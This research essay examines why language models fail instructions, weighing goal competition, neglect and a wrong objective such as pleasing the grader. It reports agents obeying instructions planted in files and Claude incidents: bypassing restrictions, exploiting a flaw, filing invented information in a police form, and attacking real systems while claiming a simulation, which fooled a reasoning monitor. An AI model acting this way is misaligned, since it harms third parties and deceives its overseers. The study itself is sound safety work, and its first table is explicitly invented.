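A small experiment can distinguish between explanations that repeated sampling can't. Suppose a developer asks for JSON and, after a long conversation, the user asks a question. The researcher varies whether the user also requests plain English (the competing cue) and whether the model believes its grader rewards prose or rewards following the developer.

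The belief has to come from outside the prompt, such as from the training documents that Højmark and colleagues used, because a sentence in the prompt about a grader who likes prose would itself be a cue to write prose.

These invented failure rates show how often the model replies in prose:

| Cause of the failures | No cue, no incentive | Cue only | Incentive only | Cue and incentive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
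| Competition | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| An aim of pleasing the grader | 2% | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Goal neglect | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Competition and an aim of pleasing the grader | 2% | 20% | 10% | 58% |

If only the user's request raises the failure rate, competition is the better explanation. If only the incentive does, the model is probably aiming to please the grader. A high failure rate in every condition suggests neglect, but inability would produce the same result. The researcher should therefore check that the model writes valid JSON when the instruction comes immediately before the question.

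Repeated sampling in the last condition alone would not distinguish the first three causes, because a failure rate of 40 per cent gives a bias² of 0.16, a variance of 0.24 and an incoherence of 0.6 whatever the cause.

The bottom row shows what happens if the cue and the incentive affect the same choice independently. The odds of failure are 1 to 49 with neither, 1 to 4 with the cue and 1 to 9 with the incentive. The cue therefore multiplies the odds by 12.25 and the incentive multiplies them by 5.44, so with both, the odds are:

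(1/49) × 12.25 × 5.44 ≈ 1.36

This is a failure rate of about 58 per cent. Adding the two increases, 18 and 8 percentage points, to the original 2 per cent would predict only 28 per cent. A researcher who added them this way might wrongly conclude that the incentive makes the model more sensitive to the user's request.

The experiment cannot distinguish competition between goals from an aim to satisfy the user, because both would produce the same figures. To separate the two, the researcher could again show the user only the "explanation" field of the JSON.

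### Constraints that make a task harder

The competition account fits some reported failures better than others. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models do worse when a prompt spells out requirements they would have met anyway. The researchers took problems that a model had solved and turned five features of its answer, such as its length, method and wording, into constraints. They then added these constraints to the prompt and ran the model again.

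Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, solving an average of 91.4 per cent of the problems again across mathematics, question answering and programming. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8 per cent of its programming problems again.

Some of this loss would occur without the constraints. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem will fail about a tenth of them on a second attempt at the same prompt. As a control, Qi and colleagues made the mathematics prompts longer without adding constraints. Six models then solved between 92.6 and 97.9 per cent of the problems again, compared with 86.5 to 91.3 per cent with constraints. The constraints therefore lowered performance, but by less than the headline figures.

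These prompts resemble congruent Stroop trials, since a correct answer that meets every constraint exists and the model has already produced it. A conflict between a right and a wrong answer therefore probably does not explain the failures. The model also gave more attention to the constraints when it failed than when it succeeded, as we would expect if meeting the constraints competed with solving the problem.

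But the difficulty could be causing the extra attention, and keeping track of five constraints while solving a problem may just be more work. Performance fell sharply with the first few constraints and then levelled off, which counts somewhat against a simple workload explanation, because workload should keep growing as constraints are added.

The model may also have learned the wrong objective. Developers increasingly train and test models on constraints that software can check, which could teach a model to put meeting those constraints ahead of answering correctly. In that case, its wrong answers should still meet the constraints, and it should answer correctly more often if it believes that the grader checks only the solution. If the two tasks merely compete, that belief should make little difference.

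### Reasoning after an instruction to answer directly

Models also tend to explain their reasoning when the user has asked for only the answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They counted a reply as reasoning only if it contained a step towards the answer, such as a calculation or a comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included such a step in 99.9 per cent of its replies to open-ended questions, even with thinking mode off.

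On open-ended questions, stricter instructions raised the share of replies containing only an answer from almost zero to about 40 per cent on average in five models, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

The loss of accuracy makes it plausible that the model learned the wrong objective. If training mostly rewarded correct answers, the model may have learned to aim for them whatever the user wanted. Continuing to reason on open-ended questions would then serve that objective, because reasoning helps on those questions.

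On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, suppressing visible reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so a model that aims to be correct would have less reason to disobey the instruction. Some visible reasoning still appeared on these questions, though less often, which suggests a habit that competes with the instruction. But a model can't always know beforehand whether it needs to reason, so an aim of being correct might still lead it to reason just in case.

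Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions in different formats and found that models could answer directly much more easily when the prompt supplied possible answers. Both explanations fit this result, because the options may make reasoning less useful or may strengthen the task of giving a short answer.

A better test would use questions such as "What is 2 + 3?", which the model reliably answers correctly without reasoning. A model that aims to be correct would have no reason to explain its working on these questions, but it might still do so out of habit. Allowing more reasoning would not work as a test here, because reasoning is how the model fails to follow the instruction.

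### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent can do two tasks one after the other, whereas a chat reply in prose usually can't also be in JSON. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) studied command-line agents. They started with 89 tasks and moved some necessary information from the user's request to a place the agent would probably look, such as a file or a code comment. They put an unrelated instruction next to that information, such as one to create a marker file.

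The agent had to use the helpful information and ignore the unrelated instruction. Mavali and colleagues combined the two abilities in one score:

task alignment = cue utilisation × distraction resistance

Cue utilisation is how often the agent completed the task after seeing the information, counting only tasks it could do when given the full request. Distraction resistance is how often it ignored the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

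| Agent's model | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

The models, which newer ones have since replaced, scored very differently even though they used the same software to run commands. The most common problem was that an agent finished the user's task and also carried out the unrelated instruction.

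Neither competition nor neglect describes most of these failures well, because the agents did the requested task as well as the unrelated one. They may have learned to follow any instruction they find while working, since instructions in files are often relevant in training, as they are in ordinary software projects.

But an agent could also do the extra step because it wrongly thinks the user would want it. If so, it has the right objective but has misjudged how to achieve it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could have the user say clearly that such instructions are irrelevant. An agent that was trying to help should then stop following them, while one that aims to follow every instruction would probably continue.

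The researcher would learn nothing by deleting the unrelated instruction, because no agent can carry out an instruction that isn't there. A more useful finding is that six defences against malicious instructions often made agents ignore helpful information too. Agents apparently need to get better at judging which instructions are relevant, which a general reluctance to follow text in files would not achieve.

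### Claude's workarounds

The case with the most obvious practical consequences is also the hardest to diagnose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

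Claude filled in a police department's tip form with invented information. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably.

Many of the actions got Claude past an obstacle. This pattern could suggest an unintended aim of completing the task whatever the restrictions. But Anthropic was searching for cases in which Claude had done something unintended on real systems, so it would not have found cases in which Claude met a restriction and stopped.

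Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report also doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether Claude usually works around restrictions or rarely does. The tasks may also have competed with the restrictions, with Claude occasionally putting the task first.

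Better evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 study of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, changed the evidence the models saw, and recorded whether they acted differently.

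Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Either the model was mistaken about what it was allowed to do, or the restriction was too weak to influence it until the clues made it more prominent. The drop is hard to explain if the model aimed to break in regardless of permission.

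Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, despite plenty of evidence against this. Clearer evidence led it to write more often that it might cause real harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise it as real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but it tended not to when doing so would have meant giving up the task. It isn't clear that more reasoning would have helped, since the model was already reasoning in support of the attack. This behaviour fits a wrong objective better than neglect, although the objective can't have been absolute if clear evidence was enough to stop the model.

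Anthropic found no single cause in training for this kind of biased reasoning. It appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did not become more common as they went on, so those runs probably did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced it, which could mean that the training corrected a wrong objective or that it strengthened the model's respect for restrictions when they compete with the task.

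### Choosing a remedy

If the cause is competition, the developer should first try to remove the conflict. In the JSON case, the software could ask the user only for a question, or convert the JSON into readable text before the user sees it. When conflicts are unavoidable, training on many kinds of conflicting instructions can teach the model which instruction takes priority.

A developer who thinks the model has learned the wrong objective, when in fact two goals are competing, might penalise every prose reply. The model could then start using JSON when nobody wants it, and still fail when the conflict is between replying in English and replying in French.

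The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a model aims to please its grader, but the developer blames the failure on the user's request for prose. The developer removes such requests, sees the tests improve, and deploys the model with the same aim. The model may then fail where there is no competing request but the incentive is the same. Steering can hide a wrong objective in the same way. The right remedy is to correct the reward or add training situations in which the intended and unintended aims lead to different behaviour, then test the model in settings outside the training.

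If the cause is neglect, a developer can shorten the conversation, repeat the instruction just before the reply, or have a separate copy of the model check the draft. Filtering out competing requests would not help much, because the model would still lose track of the instruction. Reminders also have a drawback, as Qi and colleagues' results suggest that a list of requirements can make the model do worse at the task itself, even if it would have met them all without being told.

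Combining several answers should help when errors vary between attempts. In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged.

Voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. If a model makes three independent attempts, the majority will be wrong about 35 per cent of the time when each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and about 65 per cent of the time when that chance is 60 per cent. Agents also can't submit a police form three times and keep the most common version.

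Developers can block a harmful action without knowing why the model attempted it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it finds one, it stops the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be less reliable if that reasoning is biased. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the earlier incidents, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A developer who relied on the model's explanation would have mistaken a dangerous action for a harmless misunderstanding.
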